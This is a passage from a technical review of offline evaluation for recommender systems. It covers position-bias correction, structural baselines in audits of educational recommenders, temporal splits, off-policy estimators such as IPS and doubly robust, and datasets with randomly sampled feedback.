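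The condition is harder to meet when a model uses many features, because two items are then less likely to be close on all of them. It is also harder to meet with a deep network, which can give very different scores to nearly identical items. Using fewer features and a simpler network helps with identification, but the model may then describe people's behaviour badly.

#### When the old recommender distorts the estimates

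In earlier simulations, two-tower models ranked worse when the recommender that collected the clicks (the logging policy) was better. Some researchers attributed this to the policy placing relevant items near the top, which makes relevance and position hard to separate.

Hager and colleagues prove that the logging policy adds no bias if the model can represent the true click probabilities and its scores can be identified from the log. The policy determines how much weight each combination of item and position has in training. These weights matter only if the model can't predict every combination correctly, because training must then accept larger errors on some combinations to reduce errors on others, and those the policy showed most often count for more.

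For example, editors at a music service may put certain songs first because they know a tour is about to start. If the model has no information about tours, it will underestimate interest in those songs and may attribute the extra clicks to their position. The earlier simulations had the same problem because the logging policy sorted documents by expert labels that the available features could not fully predict. When Hager and colleagues replaced that policy with one trained on the features, most of the effect disappeared.

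A test of the theory used simulated clicks on documents from Microsoft's Bing search engine, with a million training sessions and a strong logging policy. The test varied the share of sessions with randomly ordered results.

- **Correct models.** Models that calculated relevance from features recovered the true position effects even with no random sessions. A model with a separate score for each document failed without them, but succeeded at every level of randomness tested above zero.
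- **Incorrect models.** The researchers fitted a linear model to non-linear behaviour, withheld 36 of the 136 features, or sorted the logged results by expert labels. In all three cases the estimates were wrong, and the errors grew as the share of random sessions fell. Some error remained even when all sessions were random.

The remedy was to weight each training example by the inverse of its propensity to appear in that position, so that rare placements counted for more. When the log contained some randomness, the weighted estimates were the same whatever the logging policy, though still slightly wrong because of errors in the models. When it contained none, weighting had no effect because every document always appeared in its usual position.

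Hager and colleagues recommend fixing the model first, and monitoring whether its click-prediction errors correlate with the choices of the logging policy (the old recommender). A team could compare predicted with actual click rates within each position, separately for items that the old recommender often placed there and items that it rarely did. A consistent difference in error between the two groups would be a warning sign, even if the predictions are accurate on average.

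### What happened on Baidu's search logs

Simulated users click according to a rule the researcher chose, so simulations can't test whether that rule describes real people. The Chinese search company Baidu released a log of 1.2 billion real search sessions, with expert relevance ratings for about 397,000 pairs of queries and documents. The dataset's creators found that standard corrections for position bias brought almost no benefit.

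In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) checked this result on a cleaned subset with about 1.8 million training sessions. They scored rankings by DCG@10, which, unlike NDCG@10, is not normalised and can exceed 1. The table shows their results for models that used text features from a language model they had trained on the log.

| Ranking method | Error in predicting clicks (lower is better) | Agreement with experts, DCG@10 |
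|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.944 | 6.69 |
| Click model, no correction | 0.221 | 7.55 |
| Two-tower model | 0.213 | 7.64 |
| Regression-EM, which estimates o and r in alternation | 0.215 | 7.66 |
| Inverse propensity weighting for position | 0.214 | 7.44 |
| Different ranking objective, no correction | not applicable | 8.23 |
| BM25, a word-matching formula not trained on clicks | not applicable | 9.54 |

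All the corrections improved click prediction, but they changed agreement with the experts only slightly, and one made it worse. The choice of ranking objective mattered more. BM25, which scores a document by how well its words match the query, beat every model trained on clicks, including models that had the BM25 score as an input.

Hager and colleagues reject the explanation that Baidu's users had no position bias, because four methods of estimating it found a strong and similar effect. For the same reason, they think it unlikely that the log was insufficient to identify relevance. Three of those methods depend on the same document appearing in different positions for the same query, so the log did contain links between positions. However, the search engine probably moved documents for reasons the log does not record, so the users who saw a document in different positions may have had different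 needs.

Other explanations are possible. Users may behave in more complicated ways than the position-based model allows, for instance because of trust bias. The experts also rated documents drawn from the top 1,000 candidates, while the models trained on the top ten, and only 12.7% of the rated queries occurred in the training log. Users and experts may also want different things from a document.

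A follow-up, *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models* (de Haan and Hager, 2024), looked for distortion caused by the logging policy. The standard two-tower model reached an NDCG@10 of 0.375, against 0.366 without correction. Two methods designed to remove the distortion scored 0.369 and 0.366, so the study found no sign that this distortion was the main problem. A model trained on the expert ratings reached 0.539, but it learned from the same kind of documents and ratings as the test used. Its higher score therefore does not show whether the mismatch in documents or the difference between users and experts matters more.

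*Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that clicks and relevance judgements measure partly different things. Yu and colleagues compared models trained on clicks with models trained on a language model's relevance labels, testing both against human ratings. On TianGong-ST, click-trained models put better results first for frequent queries (NDCG@1 of 0.923 against 0.833). Over the first ten results, label-trained models did better for mid-frequency queries (0.889 against 0.859) and rare ones (0.853 against 0.847). Yu and colleagues conclude that clicks capture a document's authority and quality, while the labels mostly capture how well its text matches the query.

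They also found that correcting for position alone gave an NDCG@10 of 0.866 on TianGong-ST, against 0.867 with no correction. Chen and colleagues found this log's graph to be connected when position was the only factor. The correction may therefore not improve agreement with human judgement even when the log passes the connectivity check, so a team that cares about human judgement has to test against it directly.

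### An item shown in one slot to one kind of user

Suppose a music service shows a playlist of sleep sounds only in the top slot, and only to parents of young children. The service can still separate the playlist's appeal from the effect of the slot if these parents have seen other items both in the top slot and lower down, because it can compare clicks on those items in each position to estimate how much the top slot helps. If the service has no such items, and no similar ones to use instead, a high click rate for the playlist may reflect only the slot.

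The service also has to check which users its position correction fits. According to *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025), existing corrections implicitly assume that clicks come from an "average" user. Suppose the average user notices the second slot half as often as the first, but parents notice it 90% as often. Parents click A 30% of the time in the first slot and B 18% of the time in the second. The average correction raises B's rate to 36% (18% ÷ 0.5) and ranks B first, but these parents prefer A, because a correction based on their own behaviour raises B's rate to only 20% (18% ÷ 0.9).

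Treating each combination of slot and kind of user as a separate node would avoid that mistake. But if r also depends on the kind of user, the features for parents never appear under a node for students, so the graph always splits by kind of user. The service can still rank items for parents if their part of the graph is connected, and likewise for students. Clicks alone can't show whether parents want an item more than students do, because a difference in click rates could also come from how often each group notices the item.

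The theorem covers only combinations that occur in the log, so no position correction can reveal what students think of the sleep playlist, which they were never shown. A model that uses features will still score the playlist for students, based on how parents responded to it and how students responded to other items. If students and parents like sleep sounds for different reasons, that score may be badly wrong, and the service will not find out until it shows the playlist to some students.

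## Testing offline whether a model learned the person or the platform

Even if a log contains enough information to reveal preferences, a model trained on it can score well without using that information. A team can test for this with an ordinary log by comparing the model with predictors that use almost nothing about the person. If those predictors score as well as the model, the model's score is not evidence of personalisation.

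### Structural baselines

A structural baseline uses nothing about the person beyond their last item. It relies on popularity, order or common transitions, so it gives everyone with the same last item essentially the same ranking. Jdidou used four in an audit of educational recommenders:

- **Popularity** ranks activities by how many learners did them.
- **Course order** puts first the activities that usually come soonest after the last one.
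- **Container** puts first the remaining activities in the same problem set, topic or part of the course.
- **Transitions** ranks activities by how often they followed the last one in the training data.

Shops and media services need other baselines, such as repeating the last item. A popularity baseline should also reflect what was popular at the time. On the smallest version of the Yandex music log, Ploshkin and colleagues obtained an NDCG@10 of 0.019 with all-time popularity and 0.026 when they gave recent plays more weight. For news, *When Exposure Is Not Attention* measures popularity by clicks over the previous day or week.

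Jdidou summarises the comparison with two numbers:

lift = model's score − best structural baseline's score

structural share = best structural baseline's score / best score of any method.

If the transitions baseline scores 0.40 and the best model 0.50, the lift is 0.10 and the structural share is 0.80. The scores are comparable only if every method ranks the same candidates for the same test cases. Ties also need care, because simple baselines often give many items the same score. If ten items tie for first place and one is correct, the fair NDCG@10 is the average over the ten places, about 0.45.

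### A baseline that needs no training

*An Embarrassingly Simple Graph Heuristic Reveals Shortcut-Solvable Benchmarks for Sequential Recommendation* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds a stronger baseline from transitions and item descriptions.

1. Draw a link from item i to item j if j came immediately after i in any training history, and count how often this happened (N).
2. Give the link a weight of log(1 + N), divided by the largest such value among the links leaving i.
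3. For each test case, start from the person's last item and collect the items up to three links away.
4. Score each candidate by how similar its description is to that of the last item, using an existing language model to turn descriptions into vectors. Add half the link's weight if the candidate is only one link away.
5. Keep the best seven candidates at one link, the best two at two links and the best one at three, and sort these ten by score.

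A second version starts from the last two items. On Amazon's Sports data it reached an NDCG@10 of 0.0290, compared with 0.0210 for the best of seven learned models, a 38% gain. On the CDs data the gain was 44% (0.0434 compared with 0.0301).

The size of these gains depends on how well the competing models were trained. SASRec, a widely used transformer that predicts the next item from a sequence of earlier ones, scored 0.018 on Sports in this comparison. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Generative Recommendation Generalize?*, trained SASRec to compare the correct item with the whole catalogue. Their results imply an overall score of about 0.025 on what appears to be the same data. The heuristic's lead over that version would be closer to 15%.

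Han and colleagues found the heuristic best or second best on 10 of 14 datasets. Learned models clearly won on three:

| Dataset | Best heuristic, NDCG@10 | Best learned model, NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M (films) | 0.094 | 0.142 |
| MIND (news) | 0.055 | 0.139 |
| Yelp (local businesses) | 0.010 | 0.015 |

On MovieLens and MIND, models that read the whole history did much better than the same models restricted to the last item. In MovieLens, a film is followed by 79 different films on average, too many for a list of ten to cover. On Yelp, consecutive businesses seldom have similar descriptions. Learned models were also better at finding items more than three links from the last one.

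On Amazon's Beauty data, SASRec scored 0.0331 with the full history and 0.0333 with only the last item. A benchmark like this provides little evidence about whether a model can use a person's longer history. A team can run the same comparison on its own log before deciding what a good score means.

### Splitting by time

The usual test, leave-one-out, hides each person's last item and trains the model on everything else. Because people's last visits fall on different dates, a model tested on a choice made in March may have trained on other people's choices from June. *Time to Split* (Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues, 2025) found that 77.3% of 75 recent papers used this kind of split. *SplitLight* (2026), a toolkit for checking datasets, found this leakage of later data for 89% of the test targets in the shopping dataset Diginetica.

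A global temporal split trains a model only on events before a single cutoff date and tests it on later ones. In Gusak and colleagues' reference test, each model predicts every later event in turn, using all of that person's earlier events. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings, to measure how closely other tests matched the reference test's ranking of models. The correlation was 0.71 for leave-one-out, 0.83 for testing only each person's last event after the cutoff, and 0.91 for testing one random event per person after the cutoff.

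The first event after the cutoff is a poor choice, with a correlation of only 0.62, because it often begins a new visit. In a music dataset, the median gap before that event was about four days, compared with 14 seconds between events overall. Placing the cutoff after 90% of events gave this dataset an eight-day test period and about 8,400 test users. In some older datasets, the same rule produced test periods of several years, so the team has to check the dates as well as the percentage.

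A temporal split creates a different problem because people's behaviour changes. *INTENT* (Kvist, Lidman Hillbom and colleagues, 2026) uses repeat-last as a control because it has no parameters to become outdated. On five public datasets, SASRec lost 25% to 68% of its score on familiar items when the test moved past the cutoff. Repeat-last lost 21% to 64% on three of those datasets, which means that much of the loss on those three came from less predictable behaviour.

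The comparison can also reveal a problem with the model. On data from the clothing retailer H&M, SASRec kept 59% of its score while repeat-last kept 71%. On Amazon's home and kitchen data, SASRec kept 73% and repeat-last kept 36%. A team should therefore report both the model's and the baseline's scores on each side of the cutoff.

### The audit of educational platforms

Jdidou tested the four structural baselines and ten personalised methods on eight public datasets from five educational platforms. The personalised methods included SASRec, recommendations based on similar learners and exercise selection based on estimated skill. Each method ranked all the activities a learner had not yet done. The table gives NDCG@10 under leave-one-out evaluation.

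| Dataset | Best structural baseline | Best personalised method | Lift | Structural share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009 | 0.083 | 0.078 | −0.005 | 1.00 |
| ASSISTments 2012 | 0.276 | 0.256 | −0.020 | 1.00 |
| ASSISTments 2015 | 0.420 | 0.522 | +0.102 | 0.81 |
| ASSISTments 2017 | 0.713 | 0.728 | +0.015 | 0.98 |
| EdNet | 0.035 | 0.042 | +0.007 | 0.82 |
| Junyi Academy | 0.488 | 0.535 | +0.047 | 0.91 |
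| Eedi | 0.558 | 0.559 | +0.001 | 1.00 |
| MOOC | 0.692 | 0.780 | +0.088 | 0.89 |

The median structural share was 0.95. Personalised methods were significantly better on five datasets, by 0.007 to 0.102, and significantly worse on ASSISTments 2012. The differences on ASSISTments 2009 and Eedi were not significant, but three further training runs on Eedi gave significant lifts of 0.024 to 0.043, so one run is not enough to rule out a small lift. SASRec reached its time limit on three datasets, and more training might have raised its scores.

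Transitions was the best structural baseline on seven datasets. The other three baselines reached a median of only 45% of the best score. The comparison therefore tested the models mainly against the paths learners typically took, which the written course order predicted much less well.

The conclusion was similar under a global temporal split, with a median structural share of 0.91, but scores were lower. Part of the drop may have occurred because this test's target was each learner's first new activity after the cutoff.

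### Breaking the score down

An average can hide the cases where personalisation matters most. For each group below, the team should report the number of people and the results for both the model and the best baseline.

| Group test cases by | Sign of failure | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the person's history | The lift stays near zero as histories grow | The model relies on the last item |
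| Age of the item | Items added after training score near zero | The model has learned only item identifiers |
| Whether the transition occurred in training | Almost all of the score comes from familiar transitions | The model repeats common paths |
| Who started the step | The lift is much larger on steps the platform started | The model imitates the platform's choices |

Gusak, Sukhorukov and Frolov (2025), in *Recommendation Is a Dish Better Served Warm*, offer a way to group users by history length and items by number of interactions. They shortened users' histories at test time and found that accuracy levelled off after 4 to 12 interactions, depending on the dataset and model. When they retrained the models with fewer interactions per item, items began to appear much more often in recommendations after 6 to 15 interactions. Sensible groups for a first test might be users with 1–3, 4–12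 and more than 12 interactions, and items with 0, 1–5, 6–15 and more than 15.

A person can be new to the training data and still have a long history. In tests by Kvist and colleagues, SASRec's scores for people absent from training were within 4% of its scores for people it had trained on. The model had both groups' histories as input at test time, so the result does not show that it can make good recommendations for someone who has just joined.

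The failure was much clearer with new items. SASRec scored zero on all items absent from training because it had no representation of them. A version that also used item descriptions scored slightly higher on new items than on familiar ones in a video dataset, but its score on new items was only 10% of its score on familiar ones at H&M and 4% at a general online shop.

Results from small groups of users are imprecise. Kvist and colleagues estimate that with 1,000 users, an average NDCG@10 is uncertain by about plus or minus 0.012 to 0.019. Comparing two methods on the same cases usually reduces the uncertainty in their difference, but detecting an improvement of 0.007 may still require far more users.

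A test case counts as an **unseen transition** if its item never immediately followed the person's previous item in anyone's training history. Unseen transitions made up 72% of test steps in ASSISTments 2009 and 66% in EdNet. In the six educational datasets with at least 200 unseen transitions, structural baselines scored at most 0.053 on them and personalised methods at most 0.162. On familiar transitions, the best baseline scored between 0.103 and 0.841.

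The same gap appears outside education. In Amazon's Beauty data, Ding and colleagues found that SASRec scored 0.379 on familiar transitions and 0.013 on new ones that a model could infer by combining transitions in the training data. Familiar transitions made up only 8.6% of test cases but about three-quarters of SASRec's total score.

Ding and colleagues also tested TIGER, a generative recommender that represents each item as a short sequence of codes based on its description. It scored 0.246 on the familiar transitions and 0.021 on the inferable ones. SASRec has the higher overall average, about 0.044 against 0.038, so a team that compared only averages would choose it, even though TIGER did 57% better on the group that contains 81% of the cases.

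Junyi Academy, a mathematics platform, records whether the platform suggested an exercise or the learner chose it. The best structural baseline scored 0.649 on the platform's suggestions and 0.264 on learners' own choices, while the best personalised method scored 0.726 and 0.292. Personalisation therefore did not help more when the learner chose the exercise. It raised the score by 0.077 on the platform's suggestions and 0.028 on learners' choices, which are similar relative gains of about 12% and 11%.

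Few logs record this, but a music service could do the same with a flag such as Yandex's for organic listening.

### Swapping in someone else's history

Another common test replaces a person's history with a stranger's and measures how far accuracy falls. The fall is hard to interpret because a stranger's history also covers different topics. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) found that category labels alone reproduced 86% of the accuracy gap between a person's own history and a random person's.

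They then substituted the history of someone with similar interests. People's own history was better by 3.2 percentage points for those in the training data and by 0.65 points for those outside it, though the smaller advantage may not be real. A model can appear personal because it has memorised particular users or because it has picked up a broad topic that many people share.

Deleting the history at test time is also misleading, since the model has never learned to work without one. Romanova and colleagues measured a benefit of 4.8 points this way, but only 2.3 when they compared the model with one trained without histories. *Do Search-Augmented Recommenders Use the Latest Search Episode?* (2026) similarly reports that masking a person's searches made predictions worse, but replacing them with matched searches made little difference on average. It is therefore better to compare the model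 with the same model given a similar person's history, and with a separate model trained without histories, testing all of them on people outside the training data.

### Short candidate lists and language models

Some tests have a model pick the correct item from a short list instead of the whole catalogue. If the wrong answers are chosen at random, this can be very easy. For example, a model that ranks the correct item 100th out of 10,000 will place it first about 83% of the time against 19 randomly drawn wrong answers. Sampling can also change which model scores best. *Back to All-Entity Ranking* (2026) cites a proof by Krichene and Rendle that sampled scores may order models differently from full-catalogue scores, even on average.

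Jdidou tested four Qwen2.5 language models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on lists of 20 candidate activities because the models could not rank thousands in one prompt. Each model took a learner's ten latest activities as input and scored every candidate by how much that history raised the probability of its name. One set of tests used random wrong answers. The other used wrong answers that the transitions and container baselines ranked highest, so that all were plausible next steps. The table gives the share of cases in which each method ranked the correct activity first.

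| Method | ASSISTments 2009, random | ASSISTments 2009, plausible | Junyi, random | Junyi, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Matching words with the last activity's name | 0.594 | 0.064 | 0.568 | 0.177 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.650 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.165 |
| Transitions | 0.323 | 0.040 | 0.745 | 0.430 |
| SASRec | 0.590 | 0.050 | 0.795 | 0.465 |

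When the wrong answers on ASSISTments are chosen at random, the language model looks competent, but counting shared words works almost as well, because the correct activity is usually the only candidate on the same topic as the previous one. Plausible wrong answers remove that clue. They also put the transitions baseline at a disadvantage, because they include candidates it ranks highly, yet on Junyi the baseline still did far better than the language model.

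Increasing model size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters brought no consistent gain. These were small models from 2024, and Jdidou tested the two largest in compressed form on only 100 cases per list type and dataset. The results do not show how well current frontier models would rank the activities. Any test of those models would also need plausible wrong answers and the word-matching baseline.

### When the right recommendation scores badly

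Real logs do not record what each learner needed, so Jdidou simulated a course in which the needs were known. The course had 10 units of 10 activities, and each of 3,000 learners was weak in three units. At each step, the platform chose the next activity with probability α, usually following the course order. Otherwise, the learner picked a new activity at random from one of their weak units.

An "oracle" recommended exactly the unseen activities in each learner's weak units. The measure of true usefulness was the share of a method's top ten recommendations that were among these activities, so the oracle always scored 1.

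| Platform's share of decisions (α) | Structural share | Oracle's NDCG@10 | SASRec's NDCG@10 | SASRec's true usefulness | Oracle's rank by NDCG@10, of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.359 | 0.360 | 1.00 | 3rd |
| 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.361 | 0.453 | 0.95 | 5th |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.357 | 0.573 | 0.77 | 7th |
| 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.268 | 0.705 | 0.40 | 7th |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.166 | 0.819 | 0.35 | 10th |

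When learners made all the decisions, SASRec captured their needs as well as the oracle did. As the platform made more of the decisions, SASRec's NDCG@10 more than doubled while its usefulness fell by almost two-thirds. The oracle's recommendations never became less useful, but they agreed less and less with the log, so a team that selected models by NDCG@10 would have rejected the oracle.

The real data contain a milder version of this problem. Two methods recommended exercises with a chosen predicted success rate for the learner. Of the seven datasets that recorded results, one method ranked below popularity on all seven and the other on six. These low scores show that the platforms did not choose exercises this way, but they do not show whether the recommendations would have helped learners.

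### A score that discounts common paths

Jdidou's partial remedy is to give more weight to the steps that common transitions do not explain. Let p be the share of training learners who went from the last activity to the one that came next. The step's weight is

w = 1 / max(p, 0.01),

and the corrected score is the weighted average of NDCG@10, Σ(w × NDCG@10) / Σw. A step that half of learners take has a weight of 2, and one that 2% take has a weight of 50. The minimum of 0.01 limits every weight to 100, so that a few very rare steps cannot dominate the result.

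In a test with nine steps at p = 0.5 and one at p = 0.02, model A averages 0.9 on the common steps and scores 0 on the rare one, while model B averages 0.7 and scores 0.6. A has the higher plain average, 0.81 against 0.69, but B has the higher corrected score, 0.63 against 0.24.

In the simulation, Jdidou measured how closely each score's ordering of the 11 methods matched their true usefulness, again by Kendall's rank correlation.

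| α | Correlation with usefulness, plain score | Correlation with usefulness, corrected score | Oracle's rank by corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 1st |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 2nd |
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 2nd |
| 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 2nd |
| 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 7th |

The correction restored much of the link with usefulness as long as learners made at least a quarter of the decisions. When the platform made nine in ten decisions, the correction failed because too few informative steps remained. It also slightly weakened the overall correlation when the platform made no decisions, since there was nothing to correct.

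On the real data, the best personalised method came out ahead under the corrected score on seven of the eight datasets, all except ASSISTments 2009. The median structural share fell from 0.95 to 0.66. On Eedi, the plain lift was almost zero and the corrected lift was 0.105. The logs therefore contain information about individual learners that is mostly lost in the plain average.

The weights come from the transitions baseline, so the corrected score penalizes that baseline harshly by design. The value p also counts every move between two activities, whether the person or the platform chose it, so it is not a propensity. Many people may watch episode two after episode one because they want to, and the correction discounts those steps too. *Memorization in LLM-Based Generative Recommendation* (2026) makes the related point that common transitions are useful signals for recommendation. Jdidou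 therefore reports the corrected score alongside the plain one.

### Why a lift is not proof of preference

A positive lift shows that something about the person, beyond the last item, helps to predict the log, but the platform's personalisation can produce such a lift. On Junyi, the lift was largest on the platform's own suggestions, which it based partly on each learner's proficiency. A model could have achieved that lift by learning how the platform personalised its suggestions. Similarly, a music model could beat every structural baseline by learning that the old recommender played each listener's most-played artist every morning.

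A low lift also does not prove that a model has missed people's preferences, as the oracle shows. The test is most useful for rejecting the argument that a high score on logged choices demonstrates personalisation. A claim about preference needs evidence that the old recommender did not select, such as responses to randomly shown items, or a separate measure of what people valued. For claims about learning, Jdidou asks for outcomes from randomised sequences or field experiments, or at least for tests under several models of how students learn.

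## Reweighting the log to evaluate and train a different recommender

Off-policy evaluation uses one recommender's log to estimate how a different recommender would have performed. Unlike NDCG@10, an off-policy estimate is in units of the outcome, such as clicks per impression, so a recommender whose choices differ from those in the log can still score higher. But the log must contain some cases where the old system showed what the new one would have shown.

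In the formulas below, x is the situation (the person, their history and the circumstances), a is the item the old system showed, p is its propensity, and r is the response, such as 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. π(a | x) is the probability that the new recommender would show that item in that situation, and n is the number of impressions.

### Replay on random traffic

The simplest method needs a slice of traffic in which the service picked items uniformly at random. For each impression in the slice, the tester asks the new recommender what it would have shown and keeps the impression only if the answer matches the logged item. The estimate is the average response over the matches:

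replay estimate = (sum of r over matching impressions) / (number of matching impressions).

Replay keeps impressions at random, so they are a fair sample of the situations in the slice. It assumes that every item had the same chance of being shown in every situation, and that the new recommender would face the same situations as the old one. The second assumption is only roughly true of a feed, because a recommender that shows different items soon changes people's histories.

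With K possible items, only about one impression in K matches, so replay discards most of the data. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) contains 1,186,059 impressions of videos drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. A recommender that always picks the same video from that pool would match about 156 of them. If people clicked on 10% of those matches, the estimated click rate would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

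### Inverse propensity scoring

Most traffic is not uniformly random, but a log is still usable if the old system chose with known probabilities. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) gives each response a weight, the new recommender's probability of showing the item divided by the old one's:

IPS estimate = (1/n) × Σ [π(a | x) / p] × r.

Suppose a service made 1,000 impressions. It showed item A with probability 0.9, which gave 900 impressions and 90 clicks, and item B with probability 0.1, which gave 100 impressions and 20 clicks. To estimate the click rate of a recommender that always shows B, the tester gives A's impressions a weight of zero and B's a weight of 1/0.1 = 10:

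(1/1000) × 20/0.1 = 0.20.

The same calculation gives 0.10 for always showing A and 0.15 for showing A and B half the time each, while the service's actual rate was 0.11. The standard error of the estimate for B is about 0.044.

If B's propensity was 0.001 and B had one impression, the estimate is (1/1000) × 1/0.001 = 1.0 if the person clicked and 0 if they did not. Two impressions with two clicks would give 2.0, an impossible click rate. If B's true rate is 0.20, the standard error is 0.45, and the service would need about 102,000 impressions in total to match the precision of the first case. If the propensity is zero, B's click rate can't be estimated because the log has no responses to B.

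Reweighting is therefore less reliable for new items and new users. A logging policy that explores little rarely shows a new item, so the few responses to that item get very large weights. The log holds few impressions for each new user, so a tester can estimate an average for new users as a group but almost nothing about any one of them.

IPS gives the right answer on average under three conditions. First, the old system must have had some chance of showing every item the new one might choose. *Enhancing Counterfactual Evaluation and Learning for Recommendation Systems* (Felicioni, 2022) calls this full support. A system that always shows its top-scoring item does not meet this condition, because its propensities are all 1 or 0. Second, the recorded propensities must be correct. Third, x must include everything that influenced both the choice of item and the response.

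### The self-normalised form

Chance affects how often the old system shows each item. If B had received 120 impressions and 24 clicks in the first example, its click rate would still be 20%, but the IPS estimate would be 0.24. Self-normalised IPS (SNIPS) removes this error by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of n:

SNIPS estimate = Σ [π(a | x) / p] × r / Σ [π(a | x) / p].

This gives 0.20 in both cases. The estimate always stays within the range of the observed responses and usually varies less than IPS, but it has a small bias that shrinks as the log grows. It needs the same three conditions, and with a single impression of B it is still 1 or 0.

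In *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, Raja and Vats (2025) compared the two forms in a simulation with 1,000 users and 200 items and found that the SNIPS estimates varied less. The logging policy in the simulation was about 148 times as likely to show the most popular item as the least popular.

They also report the effective sample size, a useful warning sign. It is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For a recommender that shows A and B equally often, the 1,000 impressions above have an effective sample size of only about 360.

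### Adding a model of responses

In the direct method, a tester trains a model q(x, a) to predict the response to any item and averages its predictions for the items the new recommender would choose. This method needs no weights and gives stable estimates, but the model is trained on the old system's choices and may be badly wrong about items that system seldom showed.

The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses the weighted log to correct them:

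doubly robust estimate = (1/n) × Σ { Σ_b π(b | x) q(x, b) + [π(a | x) / p] × [r − q(x, a)] },

where the inner sum covers every item b that the new recommender might show. Suppose the model predicts a click rate of 0.15 for B. The 100 impressions of B should then have produced 15 clicks, and they produced 20. The correction is (1/1000) × (20 − 15)/0.1 = 0.05, which brings the estimate to 0.20.

The estimator is called doubly robust because either the propensities or the reward model can be wrong if the other is right. If the log wrongly gives B's propensity as 0.2, IPS falls to 0.10. The doubly robust estimate falls only to 0.175, and it would not change if the model correctly predicted 0.20. This protection is lost if both are wrong. The estimator also doesn't solve the extreme case of one impression of B at a propensity of 0.001, where the estimate is again 1 or 0. With no impressions,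 it equals the model's guess of 0.15, which is still better than the zero that IPS returns.

When the outcome is a whole session, each response depends on all the choices before it, so its weight is the product of the weights for those choices. If the new recommender is twice as likely as the old one to make each of ten logged choices, the tenth response gets a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

### Small, missing and wrong propensities

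The usual remedy for huge weights is clipping, which replaces any propensity below a minimum M with M. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues, 2019) proves that clipping never increases the variance of the training objective but adds bias for every item whose propensity is below M. With M = 0.01 and a true propensity of 0.001, the standard error for B falls from 0.45 to about 0.045, but the estimate averages 0.02 instead of the true 0.20. Clipping therefore makes rarely shown items, many of which are new, look worse than they are.

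Many logs contain no propensities at all. A service can avoid this by storing the probability at the moment it makes each choice. Otherwise someone has to reconstruct it:

- **From a model of the old system.** Behaviour cloning is the right tool here, because the aim really is to predict what the system showed.
- **From popularity.** Saito and colleagues take an item's clicks as a fraction of the most popular item's clicks and use the square root. An item with 1% of the top item's clicks gets 0.1, for every user. This confuses a song that people love with a song that the service shows to everyone.
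- **From another dataset.** *Cross-Dataset Propensity Estimation for Debiasing Recommender Systems* (2022) estimates propensities from a second log and uses the average for ratings that the second log lacks. That is probably too high for a new item.

Errors here pass straight into the result. Halving B's propensity by mistake doubles its IPS estimate to 0.40.

Correct propensities do not help if something missing from the log influenced both the choice and the response. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2021) give a listener's mood and the weather as examples in *Deconfounded Causal Collaborative Filtering*. If ice cream appears mostly on hot days and the log omits the temperature, reweighting will overstate its appeal on an average day. Their alternative estimates preference through fixed features of the item, such as its colour or brand. It does not require measuring the hidden cause, but it assumes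 that the item affects people only through those features.

Large catalogues make all of these problems worse. KuaiRand's ordinary traffic covers about 32 million videos, more than 4,000 times as many as its random pool. Even a catalogue of only 1,000 items allows nearly 10³⁰ ordered lists of ten, so almost none will occur twice. Felicioni describes the assumptions about people's behaviour that researchers use in place of the missing data. They may assume that the response to an item depends only on the items above it, or that an item's effect depends only on a compact description of it, so that responses to one item can be used to estimate responses to similar ones.

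### Datasets that allow a check

A correction, like any claim about preference, needs testing on responses that the old recommender did not select. Researchers call ordinary feedback "missing not at random" because which responses are missing depends on what the system showed and what people chose. A few public datasets pair such feedback with a random or nearly complete sample of responses. *KuaiRec* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) provides the most complete sample.

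| Dataset | How people came to see the items | Size of the check | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! R3 (songs) | 5,400 users each rated 10 songs drawn at random from 1,000 | 54,000 ratings | No timestamps |
| Coat (clothing) | 290 users each rated 16 random items out of 300, besides 24 they chose | 4,640 ratings | Very small |
| Open Bandit (clicks) | A random policy ran beside an adaptive one | 2.7 million impressions | Only 80 items; no user identifiers |
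| KuaiRec (short videos) | The service inserted every video that a selected user had not yet seen | 1,411 users × 3,327 videos, 99.6% complete | Leans towards popular videos |
| KuaiRand (short videos) | The service sometimes swapped one recommended video for a random one | 1.19 million impressions, 27,285 users | Random pool of 7,583 videos |

Filling the gaps in KuaiRec's data took 15 days, and the few that remain come from users who had blocked certain creators. For KuaiRand, the team swapped random videos into users' feeds for about two weeks without their knowledge. It then dropped everyone who had seen fewer than ten random videos, leaving 27,285 of more than 200,000 selected users. New and infrequent users are therefore probably scarce in KuaiRand, although a check would be most useful for them.

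Experiments on KuaiRec also show that random sampling alone does not make a test set reliable. Gao and colleagues drew partial test sets from the complete data and used them to compare conversational recommenders, which ask users questions before suggesting items. The ranking of the methods changed when the sample favoured popular or well-liked videos, and it varied with sample size even when the sample was uniformly random. Filling in the missing values with predictions helped only in some cases.

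Models trained on ordinary logs can rank very differently on these checks. In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) trained 45 models in up to 123 configurations. They used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the configurations' ranking on a conventional held-out test with their ranking on denser feedback.

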